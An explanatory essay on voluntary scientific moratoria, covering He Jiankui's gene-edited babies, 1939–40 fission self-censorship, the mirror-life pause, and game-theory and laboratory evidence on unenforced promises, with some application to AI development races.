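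On the day the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment, and hundreds more soon joined. His university said it had known nothing, and later dismissed him. He also lost the leadership of his company. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) noted that a year later no journal had published his paper on the twins. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. According to Liu, one colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of eighteen months. *Human genome editing* reports that all three had pleaded guilty. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific law against what they had done.

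### What he expected to gain

The earlier cases suggested that scientists keep such promises partly because they need to publish their work, which would reveal a breach. He Jiankui expected people to find out, but this didn't deter him because he thought they would applaud. According to Greely, He expected the world to hail him as a hero, or at least as a pioneer. On the morning the news broke, he seemed surprised by the criticism and asked Doudna whether he should mention the babies in his talk at all.

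He had some reason for optimism. In 2017 state television had shown him boasting that his sequencing machine had "shocked the world". When the births became public, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated them as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article once the foreign reaction was clear. IVF was also an encouraging precedent. AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) recalls that Robert Edwards was similarly denounced when he announced the first "test-tube baby" in 1978, and later won a Nobel Prize for his work.

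Money probably motivated He Jiankui too, though Ferrell doubts that wealth in itself attracted him. In August 2017 he asked Lombardi to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism". A year later he was discussing a clinic in China with John Zhang, who ran a large fertility centre in New York. After CCR5 he hoped to edit genes linked to heart disease. These plans required publicity, because potential clients would need to know that the procedure had been performed.

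### Why the norm did not stop him

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that scientific leaders, used to settling such matters through small expert groups, failed to draw a clear enough line, and that calling He Jiankui a rogue lets them avoid admitting it. Charo replied by asking whether anyone could believe that he would have held back just because her committee had recommended a moratorium. The evidence mostly supports her. He Jiankui sent substitutes to take blood tests, so he must have known that he was breaking a rule. But a vague line may have encouraged him to expect a warmer reception than he got, and it may have made his confidants less sure how to respond, since William Hurlbut said that people "weren't clear what to do".

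Weak local oversight explains more of the breach. Qiu and his co-authors say that the older Chinese regulations were a very weak deterrent because they did not specify penalties. Zou and colleagues cite a Chinese professor's complaint that members of hospital ethics committees often hold several other posts and have no relevant training. The geneticist George Church found it inconceivable that the Chinese government did not know about He Jiankui's work. Church pointed to the country's surveillance system and to how little He had hidden, but neither shows that officials knew. Rosario Isasi, an expert on genomics law in the United States and China, warned against looking only at China, and the silence of He's confidants supports her warning. Oversight of gene editing in China may still have gaps. In November 2026 CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial* reported that a scientist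 had lost his job over a child's death in a trial of non-heritable gene therapy for a condition that was not life-threatening.

The rewards for being first seem to be the best explanation for why He Jiankui wanted to edit embryos, since weak rules and silent colleagues don't explain his motive. Chen and colleagues describe a system of grants, talent schemes and state media that celebrated "world firsts" and treated ethics as secondary. Such incentives were not peculiar to China. *Jiankui He* quotes Benjamin Hurlbut's view that He was "acting in line with" a scientific culture that prizes provocative research and celebrity. Rewards for being first are a particular threat to a norm of this kind because they remain available as long as everyone else holds back.

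To deter others, Greely wanted journals, funders and colleagues to shun He Jiankui for a very long time, so that every ambitious scientist would see such an experiment as career suicide. Porteus thought bad press would not be enough and that more substantive penalties were needed. Hynes conceded that self-regulation had not worked in this case, but still thought it a useful addition to government regulation. Qiu and his colleagues called self-regulation necessary but not sufficient.

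### Arguments about a moratorium after 2018

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but declined to call for a ban. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), issued on the last day of the meeting, they judged the risks still too great for trials but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials. Greely was unhappy that they had left out the 2015 requirement for broad societal consensus.

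In a 2019 *Nature* article, Eric Lander, who had helped organise the 2015 summit, joined the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang and others in calling for a moratorium on heritable editing that exempted laboratory research. Greely thought such calls were partly "political theater" and asked what a moratorium would add, since the work was already illegal in the United States, Britain, most of Europe and apparently China. He allowed that accepting the word "moratorium" might be good tactics if scientists defined the conditions carefully. Others disagreed about the substance. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who edits embryos in the laboratory, wrote with colleagues that heritable editing had great potential.

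Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and argued that parents, not scientists, should make the decision. Zou and colleagues report that he had not gone ahead by 2025 because the Russian authorities had not approved it. Although Rebrikov openly disagreed with the norm, he asked permission and did not proceed without it. His case suggests that a regulator with the power to refuse restrains scientists more effectively than agreement among colleagues does.

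Professional bodies meanwhile began to describe how heritable editing might one day be done. In September 2020, an international commission concluded that heritable editing was not yet safe or effective enough, but set out a route for countries that might want it (Saey, 2020, *Strict new guidelines lay out a path to heritable human gene editing*). In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". Critics complained in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (2020) that the old consensus had "collapsed".

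The law, by contrast, became more restrictive. In 2020 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and its 2024 ethical guidelines repeat the 2015 summit's conditions almost word for word. A survey of 96 countries published in 2020 found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. In the United States, Congress has attached a condition to spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for heritable editing, according to an interview published by Scholastica.

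In 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Unlike the 2015 statements, this call has a fixed term. The organisations' members develop treatments that alter a patient's own cells and are not passed on, and they have a good deal to lose if the public confuses these with designer babies. The same was true of Lanphier's company in 2015. Commercial interest can therefore support a norm if the firms make their money from work the norm does not restrict.

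### The start-ups, and whether anyone has done it again

Other firms now want to make money from germline editing itself, which the norm forbids. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded an embryo-editing company and left it after disagreements with her co-founder, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Her second company, Origin Genomics in New York, is testing its methods on cells. It aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie says the company will edit only for severe and well-understood diseases. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she paused and said the technology was not ready, in an exchange reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why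 gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*.

The science is improving as well. In 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported changing genes in human embryos with base editing, a newer technique, and the paper was widely covered. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* objected that the publicity made heritable editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supported. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the biologist Paul Knoepfler called the work exciting but argued for a temporary moratorium on heritable use. If the technique becomes safe, the main objection to heritable editing that nearly everyone accepted in 2015 will no longer apply, and the norm will depend on the condition about societal consensus, which scientists have never agreed how to measure.

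The three children from He Jiankui's trial are still the only gene-edited babies on record, and people on both sides of the 2026 debate write about such babies as something for the future. This is fairly good evidence that no one has repeated the experiment for fame. It is weaker evidence that no private clinic has done so for discreet customers, because sixty outsiders kept the first case quiet until He Jiankui exposed it himself.

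The norm alone does not explain the restraint since 2018. Anyone tempted now has seen a scientist go to prison, and faces a criminal law in China and an American regulator that will not consider applications. The period from 2015 to 2018 is a better test, because China's rules then had no effective penalties and several groups there had already edited embryos in the laboratory. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist went on to start a pregnancy. The norm probably restrained some of the others, though many of them may simply have thought the technique too dangerous to use. But the norm still failed, because people wanted to prevent even a single birth.

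Origin Genomics poses a different problem from He Jiankui. It works and argues its case openly, and it does not need to break the norm if it can persuade one government to change the law.

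## Other cases of scientific restraint

Two further cases differ from the main three in useful ways. The first is research on nuclear fission. A few physicists tried to keep it out of print in 1939 and failed, but American physicists succeeded a year later. The second is mirror life, which biologists have recently given up as a goal although nobody can create it yet.

The fission agreement restricted publication but let physicists continue their experiments. It is therefore only loosely comparable to the other pauses, but it is a good test of how much visibility helps, because anyone who broke it would do so in a journal that every other party could read.

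### Why the physicists failed in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then imagined would not work, and they suspected that he hoped to make money from his patent on it.

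In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard urged secrecy.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. In Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard was more tentative. He wrote that steps to prevent publication might be needed, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban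 and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that he was in the minority and asked the journal to delay publication.

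On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a concrete plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible but agreed to the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

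Early in April the French refused. Weart, drawing partly on Kowarski's recollections, gives several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. His group might also have trouble raising money for work on nuclear power if others published first. He doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, because as far as he knew only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. And even if everyone kept to it, copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany.

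A journalist's mistake in an American news release made things worse. The release said that the Washington group had announced the French discovery in February, so the French thought the important facts were already leaking out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, says Joliot apparently refused for another reason, a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement. Either way, he had some reason to believe that the Americans were not keeping quiet themselves.

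Szilard wanted to keep results secret even without the French. He argued that Joliot would have to join them eventually, because the Americans would know his results while he would not know theirs. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had the final say at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless, so nobody found out whether Szilard was right.

The French group's next paper, in April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart traces government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to the paper. MIRI, in a 2015 report on Szilard, still judges that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that project fell so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered.

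The 1939 plan to withhold results failed because it needed every leading laboratory to take part, and Joliot's declined. He had never promised to hold back, so he broke no promise by publishing. The Americans saw at once that the French had published, but this did not help, because they had no way to penalize Joliot, and the news gave Fermi and Pegram a reason to publish too.

### Why Breit's committee succeeded

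After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the still-neutral United States mostly kept publishing. But Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back one of his papers, on how to make a reactor work, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his thesis.

Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it would work well in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep this result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". He agreed only after Pegram asked him too. This may have been the most valuable act of secrecy, because German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

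Szilard also saw that not publishing would hurt some physicists more than others. He proposed extra pay for those who had not yet established a reputation, since they would be giving up publications they needed. The government committee he wrote to was almost inactive. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on making neptunium from uranium. They had not noticed that this was the first step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out the remaining steps a few weeks earlier, and Szilard had persuaded him to delay his paper. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the Berkeley paper.

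By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better system than private appeals. The Smyth Report says that he proposed a censorship committee in April at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Committee members, working without government involvement, read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and passed the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, the committee had complete control over what American physicists published on fission.

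Several things had changed since 1939:

- Breit belonged to the National Academy and acted through one of its committees, whereas Szilard had had neither a job nor a home.
- A physicist no longer had to trust every rival laboratory, because papers had to pass through a few editors who had agreed to the plan.
- The agreement covered one country and did not depend on anyone in Paris.
- German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

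The war probably mattered most. The 1939 plan had also relied on journals and protected priority, and the editor of the *Physical Review* already knew about it, but it still failed. Weart calls the episode a "unique case" and attributes it to the coincidence of a very dangerous secret with a very large war. Breit's committee also read the papers, so the episode is an imperfect example of an unverified promise.

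### What a Soviet physicist made of the silence

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to *Physics Today*, recounts that he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 after noticing that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany did not mention fission at all. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded from this that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

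The silence was easy to notice. During the war, TIME told American readers about the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals and reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Silence thus kept particular facts from Germany, such as the figure for carbon, but an attentive reader could infer from it that the subject had become important. The moratoria on research had a related weakness. When papers on a topic stop appearing, outsiders can't tell from the journals whether the work has stopped or become secret. A rival who assumes it is continuing in secret may start a programme in response, even if everyone had been keeping the pause.

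### Mirror life before 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life almost always builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

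In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work.

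Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that natural organisms might be unable to attack mirror ones, but biologists had not followed this up. Glass says there was no immunologist in the room in 2019. That year Kevin Esvelt of MIT began to study the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, who had earlier criticised the handling of the bird flu experiments, hoping he would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to prove the worry wrong. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant.

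In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that mirror bacteria would probably escape many immune defences, along with the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group had been sceptical at first. They thought the capability was at least a decade away, and asked for restrictions at several levels:

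- Nobody should be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to support it.
- Nobody should produce a complete mirror genome, or a full enough set of mirror proteins to build a cell.
- Governments and others should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA.
- Research on mirror molecules for other purposes should face no new restrictions, and most work on synthetic cells should go on.

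Some signatories were giving up their own plans. Glass said he had started "feeling ill" as he realised where two decades of his work on synthetic cells might lead. In 2025 two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. As with the 1974 pause, the claim comes from people who organised the restraint. But the field is small, several of them had worked in it, and before the warning nobody had reason to hide such a project.

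### Meetings and reports in 2025 and 2026

Many institutions have since considered the risks of mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. In June, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee told a conference in Paris that research to create it "should not be pursued". Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

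Other bodies were more guarded. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop in Washington, where speakers disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be, and one thought it too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international action, such as a dedicated global forum to define "red lines". Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

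None of this was a moratorium in the strict sense. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one. He thought a promise not to do research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial, and he was still arguing for it in July, in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026).

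### Where to draw the line

The sharpest dispute is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins much faster than chemists can, which would help both drug companies and anyone trying to build a mirror cell. The 2024 article did not list it among the things nobody should make. Adamala now sees it as the natural place to stop. Fady would also prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. Even Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, who told Ornes that mirror organisms are about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, said at the Washington workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

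Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years from finishing. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argues that mirror cells are too remote a prospect to justify halting basic research. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell needs hundreds or thousands of components, many of which nobody has yet characterised. He proposes a later checkpoint, when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He thinks this would still leave time for regulation, because making a mirror version from scratch would be much harder.

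Sebastian Oehm, one of the 2024 signatories, answers that a line should not be drawn just short of disaster, because then even a small overstep is dangerous. This seems right if the danger is as great as the signatories believe, but some scientists doubt that it is. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror peptides provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”* in Issues in Science and Technology, which two of the 2024 signatories helped write, also calls for a more nuanced approach with a clear line that scientists can apply in practice.

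Agreement is therefore strongest about the step that scientists would lose least by giving up. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says mirror bacteria would have few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. There is no such consensus about mirror ribosomes, which have real commercial and medical value. Zhu may be right on the merits, but he is also one of the few people whose current work a ban on mirror ribosomes would stop.

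*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, estimates that mirror life is ten to thirty years from being created. Agreeing early helps because few careers or companies depend on the work yet and there is time to argue about details. But the restraint will be seriously tested only if scientists develop the missing techniques. The bird flu researchers could have restarted their experiments within weeks, whereas a biologist who secretly wanted to make a mirror bacterium in 2026 could not.

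### How the choice of cases can mislead

A handful of episodes cannot show how often restraint works, so some writers have looked for more. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people have slowed or declined despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. *Paths Untaken*, published the same year by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, discusses further examples. These cases are good evidence that people don't always build whatever looks useful, but much weaker evidence about voluntary promises, because laws, costs and public opposition held back many of these technologies. They also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody records every occasion when scientists considered holding back, and anyone compiling a list has to start with the cases people remember.

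Hidden breaches make the record look better than it is. If scientists agreed to twenty pauses and broke ten, but five of the breaches never came to light, a historian would count fifteen successes. The Biological Weapons Convention would look far more successful if the secret Soviet programme, or the South African one that the two signatories mention in Think Global Health, had never been exposed.

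The record is also biased in the other direction, because it misses many quiet successes. Weart could reconstruct the story of Turner's withheld paper from letters, archives and interviews, but a scientist who drops an idea after talking with a worried colleague usually leaves nothing for a historian to find. A scandal like He Jiankui's, by contrast, gets worldwide news coverage. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

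People also remember the successes as tidier than they were. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", though people now often cite it as a model.

Other cases involve projects that nobody much wanted. If no mirror bacterium exists in 2050, the 2024 signatories may get the credit, but the work may have been too hard or not worth the money. The 2019 grants are some evidence that scientists would otherwise have tried. Such evidence is easiest to collect before the outcome is known, by recording who wanted to do the work, what they had already spent and what they gave up. Researchers can still ask the scientists who wanted to create mirror life.

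## Theory and laboratory experiments on promises nobody enforces

Whether scientists gain by keeping a promise to stop often depends on what their rivals do. Game theorists have two standard models for such situations, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A moratorium can resemble either, depending on how dangerous the participants think the research is.

### Two games a moratorium can resemble

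Suppose two laboratories have agreed to postpone an experiment. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, from public trust and a safer start later. If only one goes ahead, it gets 5 for being first and the other gets 0. If both go ahead, each gets 1. Suppose also that once anyone has done the experiment, both laboratories face the same risk of a disaster, and the expected loss is subtracted from each one's payoff. These invented numbers illustrate how beliefs about risk change the game.

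| What happens | Payoff to a laboratory if the expected cost is 1 | Payoff if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It goes ahead alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both go ahead | 0 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | −1 | −3 |

When the expected cost is 1, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. When the expected cost is 3, they are in an assurance game. Each now does best when both hold back, and the only good reason to break the agreement is a suspicion that the other will.

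Scientists need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. If the expected harm is 3, it makes sense for a scientist to hold back if she thinks her rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If the expected harm is 11, 10% is enough. But the two sides also have to agree about the danger. If one scientist puts the harm at 3 and knows that the other puts it at 1, she should expect the other to go ahead, and her best reply is to go ahead too.

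The example assumes that one breach does all the damage. If each laboratory's work carried a separate risk, with an expected loss of 3, each would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and nobody would need an agreement. Paul Berg was in roughly this position in 1971, when he postponed his tumour-virus experiment on his own.

Economists have studied the same contrast in climate policy. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the benefit of avoiding a catastrophic threshold far exceeds the cost, countries only need to coordinate, and "nature herself enforces an agreement". *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* adds a condition. In its example, a large emitter such as China or the United States has a selfish reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will, because its own cuts then prevent the catastrophe.

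Writers on AI disagree about which game applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that two powers competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) are in a prisoner's dilemma. It then argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it increases the risks, may bring less advantage than its supporters think, and makes the rival more likely to race.

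### When hiding a breach pays

Neither game distinguishes between breaking a promise openly and breaking it in secret. A different model, again only an illustration, does so with four quantities:

- **G** is what a scientist stands to gain from the forbidden work.
- **v** is the share of that gain that the scientist can enjoy only by disclosing the work, such as credit for a discovery.
- **d** is the probability that others discover work the scientist has tried to hide.
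- **L** is the cost of becoming known as someone who broke the promise.

An open breach is worth G − L, the scientist's gain minus the loss from being found out. A hidden breach is worth (1 − v)G − dL, because the scientist gives up v, the share of the gain that depends on disclosure, but suffers the loss only if someone finds out, which happens with probability d. If keeping the promise is worth zero, the scientist does at least as well by keeping it when L is at least G and dL is at least (1 − v)G.

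If the gain from a breach (G) is 10 and the loss from exposure (L) is 15, an open breach leaves the scientist 5 worse off. Suppose a hidden breach has a 10% chance of discovery (d = 0.1). If 90% of the gain depends on disclosure, a hidden breach is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the scientist does better to keep the promise even though discovery is unlikely. If only 20% of the gain depends on disclosure, a hidden breach is worth 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. To deter it, inspectors would have to raise the chance of discovery from 10% to about 53%, or the loss from exposure would have to rise from 15 to 80.

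Publication can thus substitute for inspection where the share v is high, as it usually is in academic biology. The share is lower where a firm can profit from a trade secret, and close to zero in a weapons programme such as Biopreparat.

The condition that L must be at least G is easy to overlook. He Jiankui expected admiration, so by his estimate L was small or even negative. Whether a scientist keeps the promise depends on what they believe about d and L, and people planning something in secret may well be too optimistic about both.

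The model also leaves out the delay before a breach is discovered. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in an analysis of AI firms that have agreed to slow down. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before a rival responds, and the more attractive cheating becomes.

### More participants, more ways to fail

If each participant has an independent 2% chance of breaking a promise, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, in a group of five and about 0.45 in a group of forty. For the group of forty to reach 0.90, each participant's chance of breaking the promise would have to fall to 0.26%, about an eighth of the original 2%.

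A promise is more likely to fail the longer it has to last, just as it is when more participants are involved. If the 2% chance applies to each participant every year, the probability that all five get through ten years is 0.36. This is a reason to expect a pause of a few months to hold better than a norm with no end date.

The formula's weakest assumption is that scientists decide independently. Scientists who rely on the same funder will tend to hold back or go ahead together, which makes full compliance more likely than the formula predicts. But one known breach may encourage others, and the moratorium can then collapse.

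People who break a moratorium need not be selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all want only what is best for everyone, and any of whom could take a step that affects the rest. Each member judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts on that judgement. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably realise it, but it takes only one mistaken person to go ahead. The step therefore happens more often than it should. The 2% in the calculation above could be the chance that a well-meaning scientist misjudges the risk.

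In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the curse to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Penalties only partly solve the problem, because a scientist convinced that an experiment will save lives may accept them. Bostrom and colleagues argue for a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the group would decide. A vote like the one at Asilomar has this effect if the losing side respects it, because many people would then have to be mistaken before a harmful step was taken.

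A drawback of conformity is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even the paper proposing the principle of conformity concedes that the historical record does not support it. This objection seems weaker against a short moratorium, which only delays a good idea, than against a permanent norm.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI, where the least cautious developer might determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably had no realistic chance of succeeding, so the number whose restraint mattered was likely far smaller.

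### Knowing how rivals are doing

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled an AI race and found that the danger can increase when the parties can see each other's progress, though one might expect this to make any promise safer.

In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. According to Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams, extra enmity between them, and information about capabilities can each increase the danger.

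A case with two teams shows how information can increase the risk of disaster. Let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that both teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could drop all its precautions and overtake it. The average gap between the two numbers is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%. If the teams learn that they are almost equally capable, they will take hardly any precautions.

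More openness sometimes lowers the risk, though. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. Full disclosure is safer than private knowledge here because a team that knows it is well ahead is free to be careful.

A party to a moratorium therefore has a reason to keep its promise if it sees that a rival has kept its own, though evidence that the rival has nearly caught up may be a reason to break it.

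*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people in a race respond to whether they are ahead or behind. Participants chose between safe development and an unsafe kind that was faster and offered a chance to catch up. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern.

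### Agreements with and without penalties

If people care only about their own earnings, an unenforced promise should not change what they do when cheating pays. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) with groups that could only talk, groups that could only penalise one another, and groups that could do both. Ostrom summarised the results of this line of experiments in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002).

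In each of a series of rounds, eight people divided tokens between an activity with a fixed return and a shared resource. Like a fishery, the resource became less profitable for everyone if the group put in too much. The group earned most when it invested 36 tokens in the resource. Selfish players would be expected to invest 64 in total, which would earn the group 39% of the maximum. Each player took home $15 to $25 for a session of up to 90 minutes.

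Groups that could talk usually worked out the best total and agreed on how to share it. Each player then decided in private. The group's results showed whether someone had cheated, but not who. The table gives the results when each player had 25 tokens per round, which made cheating more tempting than in the version with 10.

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum earned | Share left after fees and fines |
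|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor penalise | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Penalise only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with penalties imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt penalties | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone helped a great deal, but it didn't stop cheating. The defection rate was 25% when players had talked once and 13% when they talked before every round. It was 4% in groups that had voted to adopt penalties, although groups willing to do so may have been more cooperative to begin with. Players who had penalties but no agreement used them so often that the fees and fines cancelled out the benefit.

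Talking did more than help players work out the best strategy. Ostrom describes a study in which the experimenter told players what that strategy was, and the effect lasted only one round. In the groups that talked, players also got commitments from each other and scolded cheaters, even without knowing who they were.

Even the groups without penalties had more information than most scientists in a moratorium have, because each round's results revealed any cheating. Where penalties were available, players also saw what each person had invested, identified by computer number. The most successful agreements in the table therefore had monitoring as well as promises.

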